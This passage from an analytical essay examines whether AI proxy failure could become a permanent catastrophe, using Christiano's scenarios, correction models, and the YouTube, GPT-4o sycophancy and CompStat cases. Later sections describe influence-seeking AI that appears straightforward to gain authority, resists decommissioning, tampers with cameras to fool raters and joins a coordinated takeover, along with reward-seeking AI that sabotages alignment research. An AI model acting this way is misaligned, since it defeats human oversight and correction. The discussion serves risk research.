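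Duvenaud compares people in this position to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but these representatives can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and they slowly become a minor interest group. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, and even the monkeys with index funds eventually sell and go broke paying rent. The analogy assumes that loyal representatives will always be at a disadvantage, which Greenblatt denies. If they could invest as well as anyone else, the monkeys' funds would grow along with the rent.

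Another reason Davidson expects the problem to end is that AI may not stay partly aligned for long. Companies could have millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, work on alignment for years. If those researchers are even moderately trustworthy, they should make some progress, and their better-aligned successors should make more. If they sabotage the work instead, the danger comes from AI that seeks power. A case between these is AI that seeks reward, doesn't care whether alignment gets solved, and doesn't try to hide its failures once it has been rewarded. Davidson thinks people would probably notice that this AI's research was making no progress. They are least likely to notice if they judge the research mainly by whether reviewers find it convincing, because the AI would have learned to produce convincing research.

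## Whether correction keeps the harm bounded

The theorem about unlimited harm assumes that people give a robot one proxy and never change it. In practice people notice failures and repair them, which is the main objection to the fourth premise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when repair is enough to keep the harm bounded, and their conditions are a good guide to what to look for in real cases.

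### When updating the proxy is enough

In this version of the model, the person checks the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because before the first one a wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only sure protection against such a robot is to switch it off immediately.

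Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it takes resources from omitted attributes only when it spends them on counted ones. The person counts the attributes where a little more of the resource currently does the most good. They prove in Theorem 3 that, within some region around the current state, any efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true value. If the robot's speed is below ε and the time between checks is δ, it moves less than ε × δ before the person sees the result. If that keeps it inside the region, people gain in every interval between checks.

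The land example shows how much timing matters. Suppose the region starts with 0.5 square kilometers each of factories and data centers, and 1.5 each of farms and reservoirs. Factories and data centers are scarcer, so the proxy counts those. Each month the robot converts 0.1 square kilometers of farms into factories and the same area of reservoirs into data centers.

| Months until the first check | True value by then |
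|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0 (the best possible) |
| 10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | −1.35 |
| 14 | −3.32 |

People who check the robot every month can stop it at the best point, but those who check once a year end up worse off than if they had never switched it on. If the robot worked twice as fast, people would have to check twice as often for the same result.

The model also assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world at each check, including everything the proxy leaves out, and that the robot doesn't hinder the update. The first assumption fails in Christiano's Part I, where the city council learns about crime only through measures that the system is optimizing. So the result doesn't settle the dispute, but it suggests asking how people discovered a real failure, how long that took, and whether they could then change anything.

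### YouTube's changing targets

Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) describes a correction that went fairly well. In early 2011, YouTube's engineers had a machine learning system recommend whatever got the most clicks, and views rose sharply. Then they saw that someone searching for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try another video. The system counted each of these clicks as a success. On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched its target to watch time. One maker of misleading videos phoned to complain that he would have to go back to work, and daily views fell by about 20 percent.

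The repair took about a year, under favorable conditions. The engineers could see people abandoning videos, and one company controlled the whole system. The change was also profitable, because people who watch longer see more advertisements. YouTube told video makers at the time that more watching would bring them more revenue and was a sign of happier viewers.

Watch time also had faults. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, reported complaints from inside and outside YouTube that the metric rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube had also begun tracking "quality watch time", but was still deciding what quality meant. Asking viewers didn't fully solve the problem, since people who seek out extreme videos tend to like them. One channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its latest videos.

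In a later account of its recommender, YouTube describes surveys that ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Few people answer, so a model predicts how everyone else would have rated the videos. Human reviewers also rate videos, and their ratings train a classifier that finds "borderline" material, such as claims that orange juice cures cancer. YouTube began demoting such videos in 2019, and says this cut by 70 percent the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. If the company uses the same classifier to count borderline videos, that figure excludes any that the classifier misses.

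Some faults remain. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American users and found that 44 percent didn't know about the "Not interested" button, one of the few ways they can correct the system themselves. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré warned against assuming that all watch time is valuable, because viewers may be waiting for a payoff that never comes, as with the teaser trick in the earlier example.

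Christiano predicted that repairs would turn into new proxies, and YouTube did go from clicks to watch time to surveys to predicted survey answers. But these repairs also worked, at least by the company's own account, and they didn't always reduce viewing. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months. This looks more like a company fixing the worst faults several years late and tolerating others than a harm that grows with every repair.

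### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI repaired a failure much faster in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended five days after the release began.

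GPT‑4o's sycophancy was an unusually easy failure to catch. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the flattery was blatant enough that many of them noticed it. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the chatbot endorsing delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI also still had the old model, so it had a version to go back to.

The events before the release are less reassuring. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it.

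OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy, and that it will hold back a model on its testers' judgment even when the metrics look good. The second promise seems more valuable, because developers can optimize a sycophancy score but would find it hard to train against a tester's unease. But that unease is also hard to defend in a meeting when every metric is improving. A milder form of the same fault that pleased users without embarrassing anyone would probably have stayed in place for longer than a weekend.

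### CompStat

Police statistics show how correction can stall when the people who run a system don't want to hear about its faults. The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. At regular meetings, senior officers held precinct commanders to account for their latest crime figures. Some officers falsified the figures to deceive their superiors, so this isn't non-adversarial proxy failure as defined here, but it is still useful evidence about how long people take to fix a measure that matters to powerful institutions.

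Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014), in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, surveyed 1,770 retired New York officers. Among those who retired before CompStat, 30.3 percent knew of crime reports that colleagues had changed to make the numbers look better. The figure was 34.5 percent for those who retired between 1994 and 2001, and 55.5 percent for 2002 to 2012. Officers described recording burglaries as trespassing and splitting a robbery into a theft and an assault, both minor offenses. A whistleblower taped supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come back to the station. That requirement works much like the questionnaire in the policing example, and people came up with it without AI.

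Many people noticed the problem. Two police unions complained publicly in 2004. Hospitals recorded 25,181 emergency-room visits for assault in 1999 and 47,779 in 2006, while the police department reported a decline. In 2005, the head of a city anti-corruption commission resigned because the department wouldn't show him its crime reports and the mayor wouldn't force it to. The police commissioner did not appoint a review until 2011. The review reported two years late and examined the auditing system but not the victims' complaints themselves.

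CompStat continued to spread after the unions' complaint. Eterno and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which 79 percent of 166 police agencies used it, and just over half said they had adopted it between 2006 and 2010.

The survey relies on memory, and some of the retirees may have heard about the changes secondhand. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, published an article disputing that New York's fall in crime was illusory. Both sides could be partly right, since crime can fall a great deal while the police also trim the figures.

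Evidence from other cities is also mixed. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) compared 47 large police departments from 1990 to 2013. CompStat was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offenses per city each year, a rise in the number of rape reports that police dismissed as unfounded, and no fall in serious crime. Pasha found some reduction in crime in small and medium-sized cities, along with more arrests of Black people, especially juveniles. So researchers with many years of data still disagreed about whether CompStat reduced crime at all. This disagreement closely resembles the divided opinion in Christiano's Part I.

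Eckhouse's model also explains why closer supervision can make things worse. An officer can make minor arrests, which always produce a result, or pursue a long investigation, which produces one with probability p. A supervisor checks with probability m and imposes a penalty z if there is nothing to show. If the investigation would be worth y to the officer without any checks, its value with them is:

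y − (1 − p) × m × z

Suppose the investigation is worth 10 to the officer and minor arrests are worth 8. Half of all investigations stall, and the officer loses 10 if a check finds a stalled one. With a 20 percent chance of a check, the investigation is worth 9 on average, so the officer pursues it. With a 60 percent chance, it is worth only 7, so the officer makes minor arrests instead, even though both the officer and the supervisor would prefer the investigation to succeed.

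Checking more often helps only if the check shows something besides the proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, frequent checks protect people because the person sees the real state of the world. CompStat supervisors instead saw recorded results, in which an officer with an unfinished investigation looked the same as an officer who had done no work.

### Whether society would fight back

Societies correct harms too, as companies and city governments do. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual catastrophe leave out most of what societies do when a technology harms them. He finds that in these accounts, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, every feedback loop makes the risk worse. Because they include no loops that slow the risk, he thinks the smooth slide into powerlessness they describe is unlikely.

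One missing factor is how people interpret their situation, because they act on their beliefs and can change the situation by doing so. For example, if depositors fear that a bank will fail and all withdraw their money, they can cause it to fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could prevent a takeover by leading people to restrict AI first. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological one.

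Mobilization and conflict are missing too. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike partly over AI, and campaigners have staged hunger strikes and tried to corrupt training data. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than weavers were. Jedlička also expects opposition from people who depend on AI companies for their living or have grown attached to AI companions, which could lead to a long fight between two camps. The fight would probably go differently in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions are so different.

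This is a fair criticism of any story in which billions of people lose their influence and hardly react. But people can react without correcting the problem. Jedlička points out that people mobilize against whomever they blame for layoffs, whether or not AI caused them, so a movement could easily attack the wrong target. The machine breakers had little lasting effect, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. Some harms also become clear only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies' escape from many technological traps so far doesn't guarantee that they will escape this one.

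Courts have started to react. Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or running their platforms. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) adds that Google planned to appeal, and that a separate trial in New Mexico had ended with $375 million in damages against Meta. The Los Angeles verdict came 14 years after YouTube made watch time its target, a longer delay than in the already slow case of CompStat. The verdict shows that people outside a company can reach their own judgment about a product that scores well on the company's measures, but it doesn't show that the companies will change their designs.

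Christiano's answer to such hopes is that people will come to judge the repairs by measures too. The YouTube and OpenAI cases partly support this. But in each case, the evidence against the proxy came from a source nobody was optimizing: engineers who saw viewers give up on videos, testers who felt vaguely uneasy, hospital records, and retired officers. These sources were reliable because nobody's promotion depended on them. If New York had rewarded its hospitals for reporting fewer assaults, the emergency-room figures might have become as unreliable as the police figures. Christiano's argument therefore requires optimization to spread to nearly every source people could use as a check, which is a much stronger claim than that most repairs are imperfect.

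### What it would take for correction to fail everywhere

One way correction could fail is if people lost every independent source of information. AI systems would have to run or influence the police, hospitals, newspapers, courts and personal advisers, and their errors would have to be biased in the same direction. If each source became less accurate but their errors were unrelated, the sources would still contradict one another and give people a reason to investigate.

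Correction can also fail when people are well informed but unable to act. New York's police unions knew that officers were downgrading crimes and said so in 2004, but the commissioner didn't appoint a review until 2011. This kind of failure takes less optimization, and CompStat suggests that such a deadlock can last for years without AI. To be existential, it would have to last much longer and extend beyond one police department to voters, courts and rival institutions. Whether dependence on AI could make it last is a separate question.

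Correction could also come too late. Of the repairs described here, one took five days and another about a year, while CompStat took nine years to get from a public complaint to an official report. All of these would be fast enough for a harm that takes a century to become irreversible, but only the five-day repair would be fast enough for one that takes a month. AI might shorten the time people have to correct a harm, but it can also help them look for failures, so it could make timely correction either more or less likely.

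Finally, correction would have to fail in every country that could still change course. Suppose there are 20 such countries and correction has a 90 percent chance of failing in each. If those chances are independent, the probability that it fails in all 20 is about 12 percent. At 50 percent each, it is about one in a million. If the countries all use the same few AI models and face the same competitive pressure, the failures would be far from independent, and the probability that correction fails in all 20 could approach the probability that it fails in a single country.

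Differences between countries would also help people notice a failure. Eckhouse could estimate CompStat's effect on policing because cities adopted it at different times, which left some without it for comparison. If every city had adopted it in the same year, the extra arrests would have been much harder to distinguish from a national trend.

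## What could make a bad arrangement permanent

The fifth premise, that the result is permanent, is a strong claim over long periods. If people living in a badly run AI economy have only a 1 percent chance each year of fixing it, the chance that it is still badly run is about 37 percent after 100 years, but about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 years. The arrangement lasts only if something pushes the yearly chance of repair close to zero and keeps it there.

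Part I of *What failure looks like* barely explains what could make a bad arrangement permanent. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, proposes five mechanisms: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, real ambiguity about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI, and opposition from the AI systems themselves. Clarke uses the first three only to explain delay, and the last two to explain why the delay would become permanent. Opposition requires AI systems that seek influence, and whether they would is a separate question. A critic later argued that dependence can't make the delay permanent, so only AI that seeks power could.

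### Short-term incentives

Competition discourages restraint here, as it does in the Production Web, and elections discourage it in governments. Clarke gives the example of crime-prediction software that US police departments kept using even though it was biased against people of color. Keeping the software cost less than hiring staff to think about fairness, and a police chief who dropped it would probably have had to report more crime, which is bad for a chief's career.

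Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the example because, if the software really lowers crime and costs, people might on reflection prefer it to officers with biases of their own. Clarke accepted this, but added that a sensible choice in one case can set a precedent that is hard to undo once the systems are more powerful.

The critic objects that these incentives already exist, and that there is no obvious reason they would be much harder to overcome in several hundred years than they are now. That seems right about incentives alone. In 1987, countries agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though they had commercial reasons to keep making them.

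One reply is that if cautious countries fall a little further behind every year, as in Greenblatt's case of a recurring disadvantage, they may end up with too little power for their agreement to matter. But for a bad arrangement to last, their rivals would also have to be content with the results, and leaders who suffered from a bad proxy would have a motive to fix it.

### Regulatory capture

People who profit from a proxy will try to protect it. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which knew that viral misinformation and its handling of user data had caused problems in the 2016 US presidential election. It still spent $17 million in 2019 lobbying a government that was considering new rules. A company with much better AI could afford to spend far more on lobbying.

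The critic answered that this is a worry about the people who run AI companies, because AI that does exactly what they intend won't help if they have bad values and act on them forever. That is a fair point about what alignment research can achieve, but the proxy problem remains, because profit can be a bad stand-in for the public's interests even when AI pursues it as the owners asked.

It is harder to explain why capture would last for centuries. Lobbyists would have to keep winning even as the people who pay them die, fall out or go bankrupt. Even rulers with far more power than a company usually lose it, mostly for reasons other than aging. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis estimating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Permanent capture would therefore require the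 companies to hold off rivals and rebellions as well as regulators.

### Ambiguity and the loss of independent evidence

The disagreement in Part I is hard to settle because people who think the world is fine can cite improving figures, while those who disagree may have only a vague sense that life could be better. Clarke compares this to the argument over whether capitalism is good in the long run. AI could also spread misinformation that distracts people trying to understand the problem, even if it convinces no one.

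The critic again objected that people are already confused about many things, and that it isn't clear why the confusion would get worse over centuries. Evidence usually accumulates, and a growing harm should become easier to see. A defender of Clarke's mechanism therefore has to explain how evidence could get worse, leaving people more confident but no better informed.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a model in which this happens. Imagine 100 people and a chatbot trying to estimate the number of burglaries in a city. Each person regularly makes a rough measurement, tells the chatbot what they now believe, and hears its summary of what everyone believes. They treat the summary as fresh evidence, although it already contains their own opinion. They become more confident, and their added confidence goes into the next summary. Let N be the number of people plus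 the chatbot, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is how many times as much a piece of evidence counts after each trip from the people to the chatbot and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, it is 1.21. After 50 round trips, an early measurement counts almost 14,000 times as much as it did at first, so its error outweighs whatever people learn later. If both weights are 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so repeated evidence counts for less on each trip and the group finds the right answer.

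A large population doesn't cross that threshold automatically, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. The model's equations also imply that the false belief is permanent only if people never lose much of their trust in the chatbot. If they later trust it much less and keep making their own measurements, the echoes fade and the new evidence corrects the error.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, opinions converged on an extreme position. The evidence from real users is weaker. In about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at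 each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. A drop in variety is also much less serious than a false belief that nobody can correct.

The AI's design may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an AI that pools people's beliefs can reliably improve their learning if it updates slowly, but not if it updates too quickly. Specialized systems trained on local or topic-specific data improved learning in every environment they modeled. Replacing those systems with a single global one made people worse at learning about at least one thing.

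### Dependence and lost skills

Society could become so dependent on AI that it would nearly collapse if the AI were switched off. Clarke compares this to electricity. If research showed that using electricity would make the distant future worse, some people would attack the research and others would try to modify the grid, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. People would also stop learning to do the work themselves. If AI handled most legal and medical work, law schools and medical schools would look like an unnecessary expense.

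The critic accepts this as a reason AI would stay in use, but not as a reason its faults would go unfixed. YouTube changed its recommender without closing the site. Clarke's comparison also supports the critic, since a country can replace its coal plants with wind farms without losing its electricity supply. People who depend heavily on a system also have more reason to repair it.

Some arrangements last because everyone has built around them. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives the example of railway gauges. A British law set a standard gauge in 1846, and in the United States the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. The same could happen with early choices about how to train AI, if later models inherit them. But people tolerate an awkward gauge because keeping it costs less than relaying the track. The more harm an arrangement does, the more reason people have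 to replace it, so this kind of lock-in is much less likely to preserve a terrible arrangement than a slightly flawed one.

A stronger reply to the critic is that there might no longer be anyone with the skills to make the repair. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who raised this concern in 1983. Former manual operators were supervising the automated systems of the time, and Bainbridge wrote that those systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

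A lost skill is easier to notice than one that was never learned. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, considers lost skills the easiest case, because a doctor's results visibly get worse and more practice can, in principle, restore them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes junior staff who never do the basic work and so never develop the judgment to spot a bad answer. Nobody notices this gap until a truly new problem arrives. By then the company may also be testing its ideas on simulated customers, so its feedback would come from AI too.

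*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) provides some early evidence of the change. Over three rounds of the study, participants' confidence in checking answers to hard problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent. Their confidence may have fallen without any loss of skill, though, since people who have watched AI make subtle mistakes may be right to feel less sure.

Economic models differ on how much human skill would be lost to automation. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models beginners who learn unwritten skills by working beside experts. When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, the best experts need fewer beginners. The rest learn from weaker mentors and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at first, but skills then improve more slowly, even if just as many beginners have jobs. If automation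 instead lets the best experts run more projects, more beginners can learn from them and skills improve faster.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a much worse possible outcome, in which a community eventually loses all its general knowledge. In the model, good decisions require both this shared knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what the community knows. An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile. The loss occurs if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back enough on their own effort, even though no AI has tried to take anything from anyone.

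Even this collapse is reversible in the model. A summary from the MIT Stone Center describes a remedy that bans AI agents until people have rebuilt enough shared knowledge, then permanently limits the AI's accuracy. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, the cultural critic Hollis Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations and that including them would change its results about stability. Both points make permanence less likely, but a ban needs a government that can still recognize what has gone wrong and enforce its decision.

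A lack of experts could keep a bad arrangement in place for a while. If nobody trains successors, everyone who can check the AI that runs a power grid will have retired in about 40 years. But that doesn't explain why people couldn't learn the work again. The AI would have the knowledge, and if it weren't trying to keep control, it would teach anyone who asked. Relearning would fail if the AI's teaching were optimized for a bad proxy, such as how well students think they understand, and nobody could tell. That is possible, but for the arrangement to be permanent, every later attempt to relearn the work would have to fail in the same way.

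### What made three earlier changes irreversible

Clarke also looks at situations that people found hard to reverse. All of them involved short-term incentives, but the reasons they were hard to reverse differ a good deal.

| Case | What kept people from stopping | What made it hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Competition, lobbying, late scientific agreement | Physical changes to the climate |
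| Adoption of farming | Farming communities outgrew and displaced others | Larger populations, lost foraging skills |
| Colonization of New Zealand | Rivalry among tribes, early gains from trade | Settlers who resisted giving power back |

A power company that gave up fossil fuels before its competitors did would have lost business, and five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union from 2010 onward. Scientists agreed only in the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to climate change. These facts explain why action was delayed, but, as Clarke acknowledges, the permanence comes from physics, since the climate doesn't return to its old state when policy changes.

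Clarke's side can answer the critic better with this case than with dependence. Delaying correction is enough to cause a permanent loss if the harm done in the meantime is irreversible. If companies in the Production Web were using up the oxygen, they would only have to avoid correction until it was gone. But most proxy failures can be reversed. A police department that has hidden burglaries for 50 years can still start counting them honestly.

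Farming is the closest precedent for dependence. Some scholars think it made the average life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labor and a poorer diet, although others dispute this. Farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and gradually displaced them. After some generations a farming community couldn't go back, because hunting wouldn't have fed everyone and people had forgotten how to live by it. People in rich countries still depend on farms, but medicine, machinery and varied diets have removed many of farming's worst effects, as the critic would predict, although the improvement took thousands of years.

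Shah found the New Zealand case a surprisingly good fit. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Many welcomed trade with the British, and tribes that didn't get guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that did. Each tribe had a reason to sell land, and in 1848 the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. By 1872, the British had a lot of influence over the country's future. The loss was so hard to undo because the settlers had interests of their own. They broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of people losing control of their future, and it depended on a rival that wanted to keep what it had gained.

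### Arrangements that people build to last

People might also make an arrangement permanent on purpose. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution with such AI and unchallenged power could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about how likely this is.

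"AGI and Lock-In" argues that an institution could use AI to prevent the usual causes of change. Founders die and successors misread their wishes, but an institution could store its goals as a complete artificial mind and consult it about new dilemmas. Copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error in the same place, the majority is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and with 11 copies that falls to about 1 in 2 billion. Soldiers and officials sometimes rebel, but AI that shared the institution's goals would have no reason to. If experience changed an AI's values, the institution could restart the original version and have it judge the changed one. The paper expresses the least certainty about this last problem, because it can't rule out every way an AI's values might drift as it learns.

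An institution wouldn't need all this at the start. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In this way, the chance of repair could fall toward zero. If people had a 50 percent chance of ending a bad regime in its first century, and that chance halved every century after, the regime would have about a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. If the chance stayed at 50 percent, the regime would have only a 0.1 percent chance of surviving ten centuries.

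In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of this view. He argues that values could last forever only if one power with stable values imposed them everywhere. He thinks only a sudden takeover by a single AI would come close to that, and he doubts it will happen. *Persistent Path-Dependence* offers an alternative in which several powers hold their territory indefinitely because defense has become much easier than attack, perhaps between star systems. This alternative depends on a guess about the weapons of the distant future.

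Both Forethought papers are mainly about lock-in that somebody wants. A proxy failure usually has no founder who renews it every few decades, and the people it harms have reason to end it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests how unplanned lock-in could arise. Governments could build the values of 2026 into the AI systems that allocate resources, and those systems could still be optimizing for them in 2050, when people want something else.

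It is unclear why nobody would rewrite the system's goals, even if governments had to train new experts first. A system that is merely out of date will accept new instructions however long people have neglected it, so one that blocks them is acting to avoid correction, even if only because of its original instructions.

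## Whether the story needs AI systems that seek influence

If every permanent version of the story includes an AI system that blocks new instructions, non-adversarial proxy failure is at most the first half of an existential catastrophe. The argument goes like this:

1. A proxy failure is existential only if people can never recover from it.
2. People will keep trying to recover, so something has to defeat them for as long as they try.
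3. Competition, lobbying, confusion and dependence on AI can delay people, but not forever.
4. The only other candidate is AI that seeks influence.
5. So a proxy failure becomes existential only if AI systems seek influence.

The critic who rejected Clarke's other mechanisms drew this conclusion in a discussion thread, and proposed treating Part I of Christiano's story as one kind of power-seeking catastrophe. Another participant agreed that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent. That participant thought that without power-seeking, AI that pursues what people can measure would be more like a bad school system, which wastes opportunities but doesn't end civilization.

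Another researcher countered that the power-seeking story assumes AI systems plan ahead, deceive people and seek power. On this view, if disaster follows even without those assumptions, the story with fewer of them should be more likely. The reasoning about probability is correct, but it helps only if the disaster would still be existential without those assumptions, which the critic denies.

The second step of the argument has an exception for physically irreversible harm, such as the loss of oxygen in the Production Web. But people could reverse most of what Part I describes, such as losing control of governments and companies, if nothing stopped them.

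### How Part I leads to Part II

Part II of *What failure looks like* explains where influence-seeking systems might come from. Developers search through a huge number of possible AI systems and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a city is choosing between two policing systems. One aims at low crime figures, and the other aims to keep and expand its own influence. The second also delivers low crime figures, because otherwise the city wouldn't choose it, so a city that chooses by results can't tell the two apart.

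Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. One reason to worry is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what developers intended. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But if its understanding of the goal is still slightly wrong by then, making it a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as correcting that understanding would. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

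The conditions in Part I then make influence-seeking hard to remove. If people give more authority to systems that seem straightforward, the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain authority is to seem straightforward. Any check on a system depends on the checker understanding something the system doesn't. Once AI systems understand more than people do, the checkers have to be AI systems too. Developers find those by the same kind of search, so the checkers could also be influence-seekers, including the auditor that the city council bought for its convincing reports.

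At first these systems mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. People may fix the small failures so well that they never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Eventually society couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together, and a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and it isn't carried out.

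One reader objected that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a breakdown. The reader compared them to the world's leaders, who could all launch coups tomorrow but don't. Another reader replied that something similar did happen in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination.

In his 2023 talk, Christiano compared the situation to a revolt. Rebelling is a losing move while each AI system expects the others to side with people, but not once each expects the others to join in. A war or a few early defections could shift those expectations. The easier it would be for AI systems to win together, the fewer defections it would take. He called his conclusions speculative and put the probability of such outcomes at "tens of percent rather than, like, very likely".

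The boundary between the two parts is not sharp. Christiano gives the example of a law enforcement system that suddenly starts seizing resources and defending itself when people detect its bad behavior and try to decommission it. The city would have the same problem whether the system was a proxy optimizer protecting its crime figures or had never had crime figures as its goal.

### The use of force

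Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the paper on lock-in, complained in the comments that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that nobody takes over the world by force. An article in Vox had described the first scenario as human irrelevance instead of extinction. Shulman argued that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so however the trouble began, AI systems would end up controlling military force, and people couldn't take it back even if they were united.

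Christiano accepted that he had failed to communicate the ending, and agreed that robot armies are an important part of Part II. He was reluctant to emphasize them because he thought people would probably lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, and that talk of armies makes unity look like a solution. He also thought developers could probably avoid killer robots in Part I by training systems to take only actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would involve facts too complicated for any person to understand. Shulman pointed out that a system could get perfect videos by tampering with the camera, a possibility Christiano himself had written about.

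Shulman also made a stronger objection, doubting that the situation in Part I could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like click-chasing on social media, and that if they have lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after Part I, perhaps in about a year. He called the post's line about spreading through the stars the most misleading sentence in Part I, because it suggests that the gradual phase lasts for ages.

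He also wrote that people should worry about AI killing everyone only because of goals a system picks up in training, not because of badly specified objectives. Badly specified objectives do lead to killing in his 2021 story, but that ending is also adversarial.

Christiano's recent warnings are about takeover. He opened his three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and a president who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than a private citizen has against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

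Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano the following week in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is that AI development is becoming automated. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano would have given a similar picture in 2016, apart from the timing.

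Proxies still matter in this picture as a source of bad motives. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the concern that training rewards AI for high scores rather than for helping people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. None of Christiano's figures is an estimate for a catastrophe without influence-seeking, so they are not evidence for one.

### When correction lowers the score

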